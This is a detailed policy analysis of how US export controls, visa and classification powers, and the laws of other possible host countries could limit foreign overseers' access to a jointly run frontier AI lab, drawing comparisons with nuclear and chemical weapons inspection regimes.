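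The wording of an entry would matter more to the overseers than how quickly BIS issued it, because BIS can leave deemed exports out. It did this in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China. A Chinese engineer in California could still see technology that her employer could not send to Shanghai. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), officials judged that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of leaks. The inspector general did not dispute that judgement, but criticised BIS for relying on companies' internal controls without checking whether they worked.

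The 2022 exemption for foreigners who work inside the United States is a precedent, but it may not help overseers much. Public comments defended it because companies needed to recruit and keep skilled staff, which is not a reason to admit inspectors.

An is-informed letter is faster and much less public. In April 2025 BIS used one to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The National Law Review reports that the only public record of the letter is a notice Nvidia filed for investors, and that the government reversed its position in July without publishing anything. A lab owned by several governments would probably have no duty to notify investors, so outsiders might never learn of a letter about its overseers. According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks complained at a July 2026 hearing that officials increasingly make major policy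 through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to all.

Internal appeals against BIS go to the head of BIS. He could hardly overrule a letter signed by his superior, the Commerce Secretary, as the June letters were by Lutnick.

A host state could also act by informal request, which needs no legal basis. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its order to Anthropic, another developer announced that it was giving its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, the developer had told the government who the partners were. The National Law Review says OpenAI reportedly agreed to give the government the right to approve certain customers.

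### How a licence application works

If a rule or letter requires a licence, the lab's application goes through these steps:

1. **The lab files.** It names the member, describes the technology and explains why she needs it.

2. **BIS checks the application.** The inspector general's account lists the checks: whether the form is complete, who the parties are, whether the ECCN is right, what the recipient will do with the item and whether she may receive it. BIS has nine days to do this and, if necessary, refer the case to other departments.

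3. **Defense, Energy and State review it.** Each has 30 days to make a recommendation. If a department does not respond, BIS may treat it as having no objection.

4. **Senior officials settle disagreements.** CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes how a disputed case goes to an Operating Committee and, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The last resort is the President. In fiscal year 2023 the Operating Committee took 614 cases, and 45 went higher.

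5. **BIS answers.** It can approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it without action or announce that it intends to deny it. In the last case the lab has 20 days to respond before the refusal becomes final, and can then appeal.

The government is supposed to decide the case or refer it to the President within 90 days. But the clock stops in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. The lab can therefore delay an unwelcome inspector by answering slowly, without refusing her anything.

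### How often BIS refuses, and how long it takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely refuses an application outright. The figures below come from its *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. They cover every kind of export, including firearms and aircraft parts.

| Period | Applications processed | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Average time |
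|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 40,765 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 37 days |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 38 days |
| Calendar year 2025 | About 30,500 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 62 days |

The "returned" column covers applications that BIS sent back without a decision. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, BIS can do this if the applicant provides too little information or provides it too late. Without those cases, the approval rate for 2023 would be 98%. But an overseer whose application is returned still has no access, and a careless or reluctant lab could cause this.

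Official figures on deemed exports are scarcer. In fiscal year 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licences for China, of which about 310 (40%) were for deemed exports. The bureau lists separate deemed-export statistics for 2018 to 2022, but its 2025 annual report does not separate deemed exports from other exports, so there is no current official refusal rate for people in the members' position.

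The Chinese member would face worse odds of approval than her colleagues. *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (FH, 2023) quotes a Commerce official as saying that about 26% of China-related applications in 2022, including those for deemed exports, were denied or returned. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post puts the share at 30.1% for the 2022 budget year, with an average wait of 77 days, compared with about 40 for all countries. Her chances are probably worse than these figures suggest, since most of the applications must have concerned technology less sensitive than an unreleased frontier model.

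Delay has become the bigger problem for everyone. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a July letter to BIS that cites reports that routine applications are being held indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. The letter contrasts the 62-day average in 2025 with 38 days in 2023 and blames the bureau's current leadership. That blame is only partly fair, because BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so most of the increase came before 2025.

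But the official average covers only finished applications, so it leaves out those still pending. The US-China Business Council (2026) surveyed companies and found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Respondents to the CSIS survey also reported much longer waits than the official average, although CSIS cautions that its sample leans towards semiconductor exports. These surveys probably over-represent hard cases, but the official average probably understates how long such cases take.

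Allies also have to wait for export licences. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to an industry association. A government can also delay licences without announcing it. When processing seemed to stop in early 2025, the association told its members that BIS had "not instituted a formal hold" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). An official with more than two decades of experience in export controls said he had never seen the bureau stop like that.

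### Conditions that leave a member with too little

BIS could also approve a licence on terms that make it nearly useless for oversight. It might let the Indian member read finished test reports but not the training code, or let her inspect the model only with a lab employee beside her. It might forbid her to tell her own government what she found. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, so a member with good access could lose it halfway through a run.

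This route would be hard for outsiders to detect, because anyone who counted licences would conclude that the Indian member had access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) also treats licensing data as subject to confidentiality rules in the Export Control Reform Act, so the conditions might never become public unless the lab disclosed them.

### Visas and classification

A host state can keep a member out of the building by refusing them a visa. US immigration law bars entry to anyone if an officer has reasonable grounds to believe they are coming to violate or evade export controls. Export controls also come up earlier in the process, when employers petitioning for several common work visas must state whether the job will need a deemed export licence.

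The State Department can revoke a member's visa, and she might first learn of it when she tries to return from a trip home. Courts almost never review a consular officer's decision, and the narrow exception mainly protects the constitutional rights of Americans whom the decision affects.

Still, a visa refusal alone would not shut a member out completely. The British member could go back to London, prompt the model over the internet and vote by video, as the French official already does. She would lose the chance to question engineers informally in person, and access to anything the lab permits only on site, which might well include the weights.

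Classification would remove more members than an export rule would. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, access normally requires a security clearance, and clearances are generally for US citizens. The Chinese-born permanent resident, whom the EAR treat like a citizen, would lose access along with the five foreign persons, leaving only one of the seven members. The US government can share classified information with allied governments, and if it chose to, the British, Canadian and French members might regain access.

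Under the order, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. That protects an ordinary private lab's model quite well. In a jointly run lab, though, the United States might be a part-owner and could argue that it controls the model. It would have a stronger case for classifying the results of tests that one of its own agencies ran, such as an assessment of whether the model helps people build biological weapons. Those results could be the best evidence for a halt.

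### What a court could review

Congress removed the usual way to challenge export control decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to invite comments on new rules and lets people ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), which reproduces section 4821, exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from both, except for two provisions on penalties. The National Academies note that the Export Administration Act of 1979 had already exempted Commerce's decisions from that kind of review.

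A lab therefore cannot win just by showing that BIS ignored the evidence or gave poor reasons. It would have to bring one of the challenges that are still available.

It could argue that Commerce had acted beyond its powers, as Legion argued about the June letter. Courts hear such claims, but they are hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused a preliminary injunction to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company challenging its place on a Commerce blacklist, because the court saw no clear violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A letter that treats use of a model as an export might be easier to challenge than most, since it depends on what the word "export" covers.

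The lab could also bring a constitutional claim. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that stopped him from posting encryption code online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling left open whether the rules were lawful, because the government can restrict protected speech if it has a strong enough reason. A US overseer who wanted to discuss a flaw in the code with her British colleague could make a similar argument. The French official would have a much weaker claim, because foreigners outside the country have few constitutional rights that US courts will enforce.

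For an overdue licence, the lab might ask a court to order BIS to decide. Even if it won, the answer could be no.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that judges will sometimes reject a national security justification. In early 2026 the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record behind those actions "slim". According to Fortune (2026), the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Overseers excluded for embarrassing a host state might be able to make the same argument.

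But the Pentagon did not act under the Export Control Reform Act, so section 4821 did not block the case. The case was also slow compared with a training run. Anthropic obtained a preliminary injunction against parts of the government's action after 27 days and a final ruling after six months. Anthropic also had strong reasons to sue, unlike a lab whose overseers had lost access.

### How few exclusions it takes

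Losing three of its seven members leaves the authority one vote short of what it needs to halt the lab, even though its unamended charter still gives it that power.

Even the first two exclusions make a halt less likely, because each one reduces the number of members who can dissent without blocking it. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each member with access would vote to halt it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that at least five of *n* members vote for a halt is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(*n*−*k*) for *k* from 5 to *n*.

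| Members with access | Dissenters a halt can survive | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 85% |
| 6 | 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 0 | 33% |
| 4 | A halt is impossible | 0% |

The 0.8 is invented, and real members would influence each other. If each member were 95% reliable, two exclusions would still cut the chance from more than 99% to 77%. The calculation also doesn't account for which members are excluded. A government that removed the two members most likely to vote for a halt would do more harm than one that removed two at random.

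The host state could shut out the authority's members through separate decisions, without any measure aimed at the authority itself. BIS might refuse a licence for the Chinese member and leave the Canadian's application pending while it asked about her Iranian citizenship. A consular officer might then refuse the Indian member a new visa, and she would lose access to anything the lab showed only on site. Each decision would look routine, and perhaps no official would have intended to disable the authority.

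All this assumes that members without access stop voting. They could instead rely on the recommendation of a colleague who has access. The US citizen could tell them "I recommend a halt" without revealing any technology, and some might vote with her. But their governments appointed them to check the lab for themselves, and the managers would object, with some justification, to stopping an expensive run on the votes of people who had not seen the evidence.

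**Exclusion from one model** would defeat most of the authority's purpose if that model were the lab's most capable, or the one doing the lab's own AI research. The authority could still inspect everything else and halt any other project with five votes. If the lab had ten models, the host state could truthfully say that the members have access to nine, but risk is unlikely to be spread evenly across the ten.

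A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and the lab applies for a member's licence on the first day. If the licence takes 62 days, the 2025 average, she sees only the last 28 days of the run. If it takes 76 days, she sees the last 14. If it takes 90 days or more, she sees nothing until the run is over and the authority can no longer halt it, though it could still try to stop the release.

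The lab could avoid much of this delay by applying early, and a licence covering several years of work would also cover later runs. The delay would therefore hurt most on the first run, after a change of members, or when the lab adopted a technique that the licence did not describe. Frontier labs often adopt new techniques, and these are what overseers most need to examine.

### When European law demands access

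So far US law has only restricted what the lab may share, but another government may also require it to share. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

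Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Today the lab could probably obey both US export law and European law. Letting the Commission prompt the model is unlikely to count as an export, and closed weights and ordinary training code usually need no licence. A new entry on the control list could impose a licence requirement on code and weights, and a letter like the one in June could impose one on all access. The Commission is a foreign person, so the lab would then need US permission to do what European law required.

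The EAR contain no general exception for disclosures that foreign law compels. The lab would have to apply for a licence and ask the Commission to wait. Article 92 allows for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests access, which might give the lab more time. The lab could offer results from American testers in the meantime. It might also propose that the Commission appoint US citizens as its experts, but they would still need a licence to report controlled details to Brussels. Withdrawing the model from Europe would remove much of the reason for an evaluation, but the lab would lose the European market.

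If BIS still refused, a lab in California would probably obey the US government. Its staff and perhaps its servers are in the United States, and wilful violations of the EAR can lead to prison, while the European penalty for the company is a fine. The lab could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine on the ground that US law had made access impossible, but it has no comparable way to get BIS's decision reviewed in full.

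The authority would gain little from Article 92. The power belongs to the Commission, so the French official could not invoke it. The article also mainly concerns models on the European market, but she needs to see a model while the lab is still training it.

No such conflict has become public. Commerce withdrew its June order on 30 June, before the Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on 2 August. The body that did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September was British, and the Commission would have struggled to argue that a model offered only to American organisations was on the European market.

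## Would a different host state solve the problem?

Member states worried about US export controls could build the lab in another country. The June letter made that idea more attractive. According to the National Law Review, French President Macron warned other leaders that month that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Solicitors Journal (2026) predicted that Brussels would treat the letter as proof that Europe needs its own AI.

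Countries differ a lot on whether showing technology to a foreigner on their own soil counts as an export. Britain mostly doesn't restrict it, while Australia made it a crime in 2024 to do so without a permit, with many exceptions. But some American law would still apply to any American code or weights that a lab took with it to another country.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* says that the country has no deemed exports and that a recipient's nationality "is not a factor". British controls apply when technology leaves the country or somebody abroad gets access to it. A lab in London could therefore show even listed training code to the Chinese member at her desk without an export licence.

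Article 10 of the UK government's *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) is the one exception. It forbids a transfer inside Britain if the lab knows that somebody intends the technology for weapons of mass destruction abroad, or if a minister has told the lab that this may be so. The ban applies to British recipients too. A minister could misuse it against an overseer, but would have to claim that the technology might be used in a weapons programme.

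British export controls depend on where people are, so they cause trouble for members who travel or work remotely. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* says that an employee who opens her company's controlled files while abroad needs a licence, even if she does not intend to share them. Encrypting the files does not remove the requirement, though it can under the US rules. Reading a controlled document aloud on a video call counts as a transfer, as does describing it in enough detail to have the same effect. The London lab would have to know where every member was before the authority discussed listed code.

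The French official could solve most of this problem by travelling to London. She would need a licence to carry the code home on a laptop, but probably not to return with what she remembered, because the British dual-use regulation, reproduced in the UK government's *Subject and Definitions*, does not apply to transmissions of technology that involve people crossing the border.

The EU's nearest equivalent to a deemed export is its control on technical assistance, which includes training and advice. Regulation 2021/821, as reproduced by EU Monitor, covers assistance to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" in the EU. The test is residence, so if the lab were in Paris, an Indian member who moved there for a four-year term would probably fall outside the rule, but a British member who visited for two weeks during each training run would fall within it.

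Even for a visitor, the lab would rarely need authorisation. Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* explains that the requirement applies to listed items when the authorities have told the provider that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in certain countries. For unlisted technology, the University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* says that hosting a researcher from outside the EU in principle needs no authorisation, even if she comes from a sanctioned country. A separate catch-all clause can still require authorisation, and a researcher who is personally sanctioned might not get a visa.

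The choice of country within the EU also matters. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, national authorities grant the authorisations, which are valid throughout the EU's customs area. *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites eight provisions that require governments to publish national measures, including one on technical assistance. Labs in Paris and Dublin could therefore face different rules for the same visitor.

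### Japan

Japan has deemed export controls, but they depend on whether the recipient is a resident and who influences her. Foreigners can count as residents if they work at an office in Japan or stay for at least six months, according to Baker McKenzie's *Expanding Application of Deemed Export*. Until 2022, a lab in Tokyo would not have needed a licence to show controlled technology to foreign overseers who lived there.

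That year the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) began to treat some residents like non-residents. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021) describes three categories:

- people under the control of a foreign government, company or university by contract, such as a professor whom a foreign university also employs;
- people whom a foreign government substantially controls through money, such as a student on its scholarship;
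- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The categories apply regardless of nationality, so Japanese citizens can fall into them too. This gives very different results from the American test. The Chinese member might not need a licence if she had no ties to the Chinese government and worked directly for the lab, but an American on loan from a US government department would need one.

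Influence is arguably a better test of risk than citizenship, but it works poorly for the authority. An overseer whom a foreign government employs, pays and instructs falls into all three categories because of her job. METI says that such a person is not necessarily a security concern. It also warns new staff that they may have to wait for a licence and the government may refuse one.

The authority could perhaps keep its members out of the second category by paying them from a common budget, because METI does not count foreign grants made in the name of a university or laboratory. But members who took instructions from their governments would still be in the third.

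### Australia

The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024) made it an offence to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The offence expressly covers supplies to an organisation's own employees and carries a maximum prison sentence of ten years. Enforcement began in March 2025, after a grace period, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024).

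The exceptions are broad. They cover citizens and permanent residents of the United States, Britain and other countries on a list of trusted partners. They also cover most supplies to people with certain security clearances from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States.

Australia's exception for listed countries requires only one citizenship or permanent residence in a listed country. The Indian member qualifies through her permanent residence in Britain and the Chinese-born member through hers in the United States. The Canadian's Iranian citizenship does not matter as long as Canada is on the list, which seems very likely. The Chinese citizen is the only member in Australia who would need a permit. The French official, who is outside Australia, may also need one, because the exception for listed countries applies only inside Australia and a separate exception for sending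 technology abroad covers only the supplier's own employees.

The Act also exempts supplies made under an agreement between Australia and other countries, including an understanding between a minister and a foreign official. If the member states set up the authority through such an agreement, the exemption could cover all seven members. But the minister can exclude particular technology from the exemption by legislative instrument, so it would protect the overseers only as long as the minister did not exclude the models they oversee.

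### China

Article 2 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals. It applies even when nothing crosses the border, so lawyers generally read it as a deemed export rule based on nationality.

If the lab were in Shanghai, only the Chinese citizen would be sure to keep access. The Chinese-born member who settled in the United States might keep hers too, if she is still a Chinese citizen. The other five would need permission to see anything on the control list.

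China also has a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Since 2020 the catalogue has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation. It is unclear whether any entry covers the weights of a general-purpose model.

### The five hosts compared

None of the five is known to list AI model weights by name. The British and EU lists mostly follow international agreements, and the 2025 American entry for weights did not come from one. The second and third columns below therefore describe what would happen to listed training code now, or to weights if the host added them to its list.

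| Host | Does the lab need permission to show listed technology to a foreigner inside the country? | Main test | Are model weights on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No, except for weapons of mass destruction abroad | Where the recipient is | Not known to be |
| EU | Rarely, and mainly for visitors | Residence and intended use | Not known to be |
| Japan | Yes, for non-residents and some residents | Residence and foreign influence | Not known to be |
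| Australia | Yes, unless an exception applies | Citizenship or permanent residence, with an exception for security clearances | Not known to be |
| China | Probably yes | Nationality | Unclear |

### Why US rules would follow the lab

If the lab moved from California to London, copying its model and code to the new office would be an export. US-origin weights, code and chip technology would remain subject to the EAR there. BIS states that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the EAR, and vice versa, so the lab would have to satisfy both governments.

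In its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, BIS deleted the list entry for model weights, so closed weights probably need no licence for most destinations today. If BIS created a new entry or sent the lab a letter requiring a licence, showing US-origin weights in London to a national of a third country could be a deemed reexport.

A model the lab trained from scratch in London would be easier to share. According to Holland & Knight, BIS used the same November rule to delete its provision on weights trained abroad with advanced US chips. The new model would probably be outside the EAR, then, unless it contained enough controlled American material or came under another rule for foreign-made products. However, the National Law Review warns that a model built on a US or Chinese base model inherits the base's legal exposure. For US export controls, that matters most when the base is closed,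 since published weights are already outside the EAR.

The lab would also need chips. The Review says that every credible national AI project outside the United States and China still depends on Nvidia hardware, and the US government can attach conditions to its export. In January 2026 the government allowed some advanced chips to go to China on nine conditions, including a promise by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on them. It could put a similar condition on chips for London, perhaps with a list of people who may receive the weights.

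Some American rules apply to people rather than items. The EAR restrict certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, mainly support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. The American overseer and any American engineers would still have to follow these rules in London.

### The Canadian member in London

Suppose the London lab wants to show the Canadian member, who is also an Iranian citizen, US-origin training code that needs a licence for some countries. BIS would normally treat this as a deemed reexport to Canada. BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports* sets out three exemptions, which have no equivalent for foreigners in California. The exemptions began as guidance in 2013, and BIS added them to the EAR in 2016, according to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*.

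All three require that the lab itself may lawfully receive the code, either under a licence or because it does not need one. The lab could then try them in turn:

1. **Canada needs no licence.** If BIS would let the code go to Canada without a licence, or under a licence exception, the lab may show it to her. Her Iranian citizenship is irrelevant, because this exemption looks only at her most recent status. It fails if BIS has given the London lab a licence but also requires one for Canada.

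2. **She is a national of trusted countries only.** This exemption covers employees who are nationals "exclusively" of countries in a group that BIS calls A:5, which includes Canada. She fails because she is also Iranian, although a colleague with only a Canadian passport would pass.

3. **Somebody has vetted her.** This exemption is open to other nationalities. The lab must employ her, show her the code only in Britain or the United States, and have procedures to keep the technology from going astray. She also needs a British security clearance, or the lab can screen her itself and have her sign a non-disclosure agreement. (A British entity can also rely on an arrangement under the US arms rules.)

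Screening by the lab might not work. The lab has to check for "substantive contacts", as under the ITAR. For BIS, these include continuing contact with nationals of countries under US arms embargoes, including Iran. Read literally, that covers phoning her grandmother in Tehran. BIS would then presume that she might divert the technology unless it decided otherwise. A British clearance avoids this because BIS accepts it as a separate way to qualify.

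The employment condition is harder for an overseer to meet. She must have been hired for at least a year, or be a contractor who works full time and only for the lab, with a schedule and duties set by the lab. An official on loan from Ottawa may not fit either description. If the authority employed her, she could meet the condition, but the authority would then have to be allowed to receive the code.

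Other members might get access to the code more easily in London. Neither the British nor the Indian member would need an exemption, because showing the code to a British national in Britain is not a deemed reexport, and BIS treats the Indian member as British. Even the Chinese member could qualify for an exemption in theory if Britain gave her a clearance, but it would be very unlikely to give one to a serving Chinese official. The exemptions would not help the French official, because sending the code to Paris is an ordinary reexport.

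Moving to London would therefore give the British government some of the power that BIS has over a lab in California. But it would lose that power if BIS sent another letter like the one in June, which required a licence for every foreign destination. The London lab would then need a licence to receive the code lawfully, so none of the exemptions would apply.

### Who could act fastest, and against whom

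If the technology is American, the United States can act fastest wherever the lab is, because it can send an is-informed letter. For some foreign-made products, BIS can give notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

A British minister can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item now needs a licence, but this power covers only weapons-related and certain military uses, and it applies mostly to exports. To add an item to the main British control list, the government must make regulations that follow the country's international commitments, and either House of Parliament can annul those regulations. A British government that wanted to exclude someone quickly would probably refuse her a visa or informally ask the lab to deny her access.

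The Chinese government has more discretion to restrict exports. Its Export Control Law allows temporary controls for up to two years, and officials can require permission to export an unlisted item if they think it endangers national security.

The table assumes that each host puts model weights on its export control list and grants no permits, and that the United States does nothing about a lab elsewhere. Every member lives in the host country except the French official, who stays in Paris. In Japan, foreign governments employ all seven members.

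| Host | Members likely to lose access | Votes left |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with a licence requirement for every country | The five foreign persons | 2 |
| Britain | The French official | 6 |
| France | Probably none | 7 |
| Japan | All seven | 0 |
| Australia | The Chinese citizen and the French official | 5 |
| China | Everyone except the Chinese citizen and perhaps the Chinese-born US resident | 1 or 2 |

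A lab in Britain or France would usually keep enough votes to order a halt. Under these rules, the overseers' access would be safest if they lived near the lab and the lab trained its models there from scratch. The lab would still have to buy its chips on terms the United States accepted.

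## How do international weapons inspectors get access to controlled technology?

States have let foreign inspectors into nuclear and chemical plants for decades, even though the plants contain technology they restrict. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom does similar work in the European Union. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites. The United States has provisions for all three in its export rules, and the countries that own uranium-centrifuge technology negotiated limits on what IAEA inspectors may see. These arrangements suit a nuclear inspector better than someone who has to study a frontier model.

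### What the American permissions cover

License Exception GOV, the EAR's standing permission for governments and international organisations, is broader for chemical weapons inspectors than for nuclear ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* permits exports of "commodities or software" to the IAEA and Euratom for official safeguards use. Exporters may send these to IAEA offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo or to Euratom in Luxembourg. The inspectorates may then take them to any country if they keep control of them.

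That permission does not cover technology. An American company could use it to ship a radiation detector to Vienna, but not to teach a foreign inspector how to build one.

The OPCW's exception covers technology "relating to a CWC inspection site" (CWC is the Chemical Weapons Convention). It expressly includes what foreign members of an inspection team learn by looking at American equipment or from conversations "in the U.S. or abroad", which are the two main ways a deemed export happens. A foreign inspector can therefore tour an American chemical plant and question its engineers without the company applying for a licence, as long as the exception's conditions are met, including that the confidentiality of business information is "strictly protected". The exception excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States, and it covers certain military items only for close allies.

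BIS may have left technology out of the nuclear permission because the US Department of Energy controls most nuclear technology under separate rules called Part 810. These rules apply to unclassified technology and assistance, according to the department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015). They can also apply inside the United States, for example when a company hosts foreign visitors or shares technology with foreign employees, according to the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

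The Energy Secretary has given standing permission for activities that carry out the 1980 safeguards agreement between the United States and the IAEA. A second permission covers work by full-time IAEA employees, and work that others do for the agency if the State or Energy Department sponsors or approves it. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* limits both permissions to work involving "no sensitive nuclear technology". Uranium enrichment counts as sensitive, so neither permission covers it.

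| Permission | Who benefits | Does it cover equipment and software? | Does it cover technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV, nuclear safeguards | IAEA and Euratom | Yes | No |
| GOV, chemical inspections | OPCW | Yes | Yes, including what inspectors see and hear |
| Part 810, standing permissions | IAEA | No, other rules apply | Yes, except sensitive nuclear technology |

The safety authority in California could not use any of these, because they name particular organisations. Two other parts of GOV might help it. One covers agencies of "cooperating governments", mostly US allies, and civil organisations whose members are all cooperating governments. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not. If China joined the authority, it would fail this test, and its British and French members would lose the benefit too. This part also excludes cybersecurity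 items, which might include a hacking tool that a member got the model to write.

The other part covers cooperative programmes between the US government and an international organisation. The head of the responsible US department, or a delegate, has to authorise the exporter in writing and specify the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners. The lab would also need a contract with a US department. This part of the exception could cover an authority that included China, but the host state would decide what each member saw. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS can also suspend or revoke permission to use a licence exception.

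Nationality can still restrict what staff of an international inspectorate may use. Under the IAEA and OPCW permissions, nationals of a few countries, including Iran, need BIS's authorisation to use certain powerful computers upgraded with parts exported under GOV. A restriction like this, read literally, would apply to the Canadian member, who is also an Iranian citizen.

### Why centrifuge owners kept inspectors out

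Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. A centrifuge raises the concentration slightly by spinning uranium gas, so a plant connects many centrifuges in groups called cascades. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the piping between them is changed. Inspectors therefore wanted to look inside the cascade halls.

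The owners of the centrifuges feared that inspectors would learn how to build them. A good design was valuable to a commercial rival and even more valuable to a government that wanted a bomb. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Khan was an employee rather than an inspector, but his case gave the owners good reason to worry about anyone who could study the machines.

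When inspectors first tried to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, the operators turned them away, according to a former IAEA official in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*. He recalled that they could work outside the plant, but could not give assurances from there that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) found from declassified files that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a common safeguards approach for more than a decade.

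In November 1980 the IAEA and Euratom began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with six countries that held centrifuge technology: the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. They set out to find a way to inspect centrifuge plants without revealing the designs.

The American contribution to this work shows how hard the experts tried to keep inspectors away from the machines. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, studied a plant that the United States planned to build at Portsmouth, Ohio. The cascade floor was the best place to look for signs of cheating, and also the place where a visitor was likely to learn the most about the technology. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures, found 84 practicable and merged them into ten candidate strategies.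 The options included:

- letting inspectors carry instruments through the cascades every week or month;
- installing monitors in the cascades and letting inspectors in once to four times a year to check them;
- putting detectors on the roof or in openings in the outside walls;
- having plant staff carry sealed instruments inside while the inspector waited outside.

The last option needed reliable proof of where the staff had taken the instrument. For the same reason, Gordon and colleagues rejected a plan for a plant employee to carry a video camera along a route the inspector chose. The operator would control the camera and could mislead the inspector about where it was or what it was filming.

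Joint ownership made an agreement on inspections harder to reach. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly ran their centrifuge business under a treaty signed at Almelo, and in the project's first year they struggled to form a common position. By late 1981, Walker reports, the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would accept inspection terms for the Almelo plant without them. He argues that the partnership was still worth the delay, because shared control made the plant harder for any one country to misuse. An AI lab owned by several governments could face similar disputes over its overseers' access, even if nobody wanted to keep them out.

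### What inspectors could and could not see

The project ended on 4 February 1983 with a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Under this approach, described in Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984), IAEA inspectors may enter the cascade areas without warning, but only a limited number of times, and do the rest of their work outside. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* notes that the approach was meant to apply equally to all the technology holders, so that none would expose more than its rivals.

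According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors typically make 4 to 14 visits a year and ask to be inside the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. In some countries they cannot visit at night or at weekends.

Once inside the cascade hall, inspectors look for equipment that could feed in or remove undeclared uranium. They trace the pipes to see whether anyone has connected cascades in a different order, and compare the hall with reference photographs from earlier visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up any traces of highly enriched uranium. In principle they may take gas samples there, but plants seldom allow it.

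One of the most useful measurements inspectors make requires no knowledge of the centrifuge. *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes a gamma-ray instrument that inspectors point at a cascade's pipes to check whether the gas inside is more than 20% uranium-235, the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

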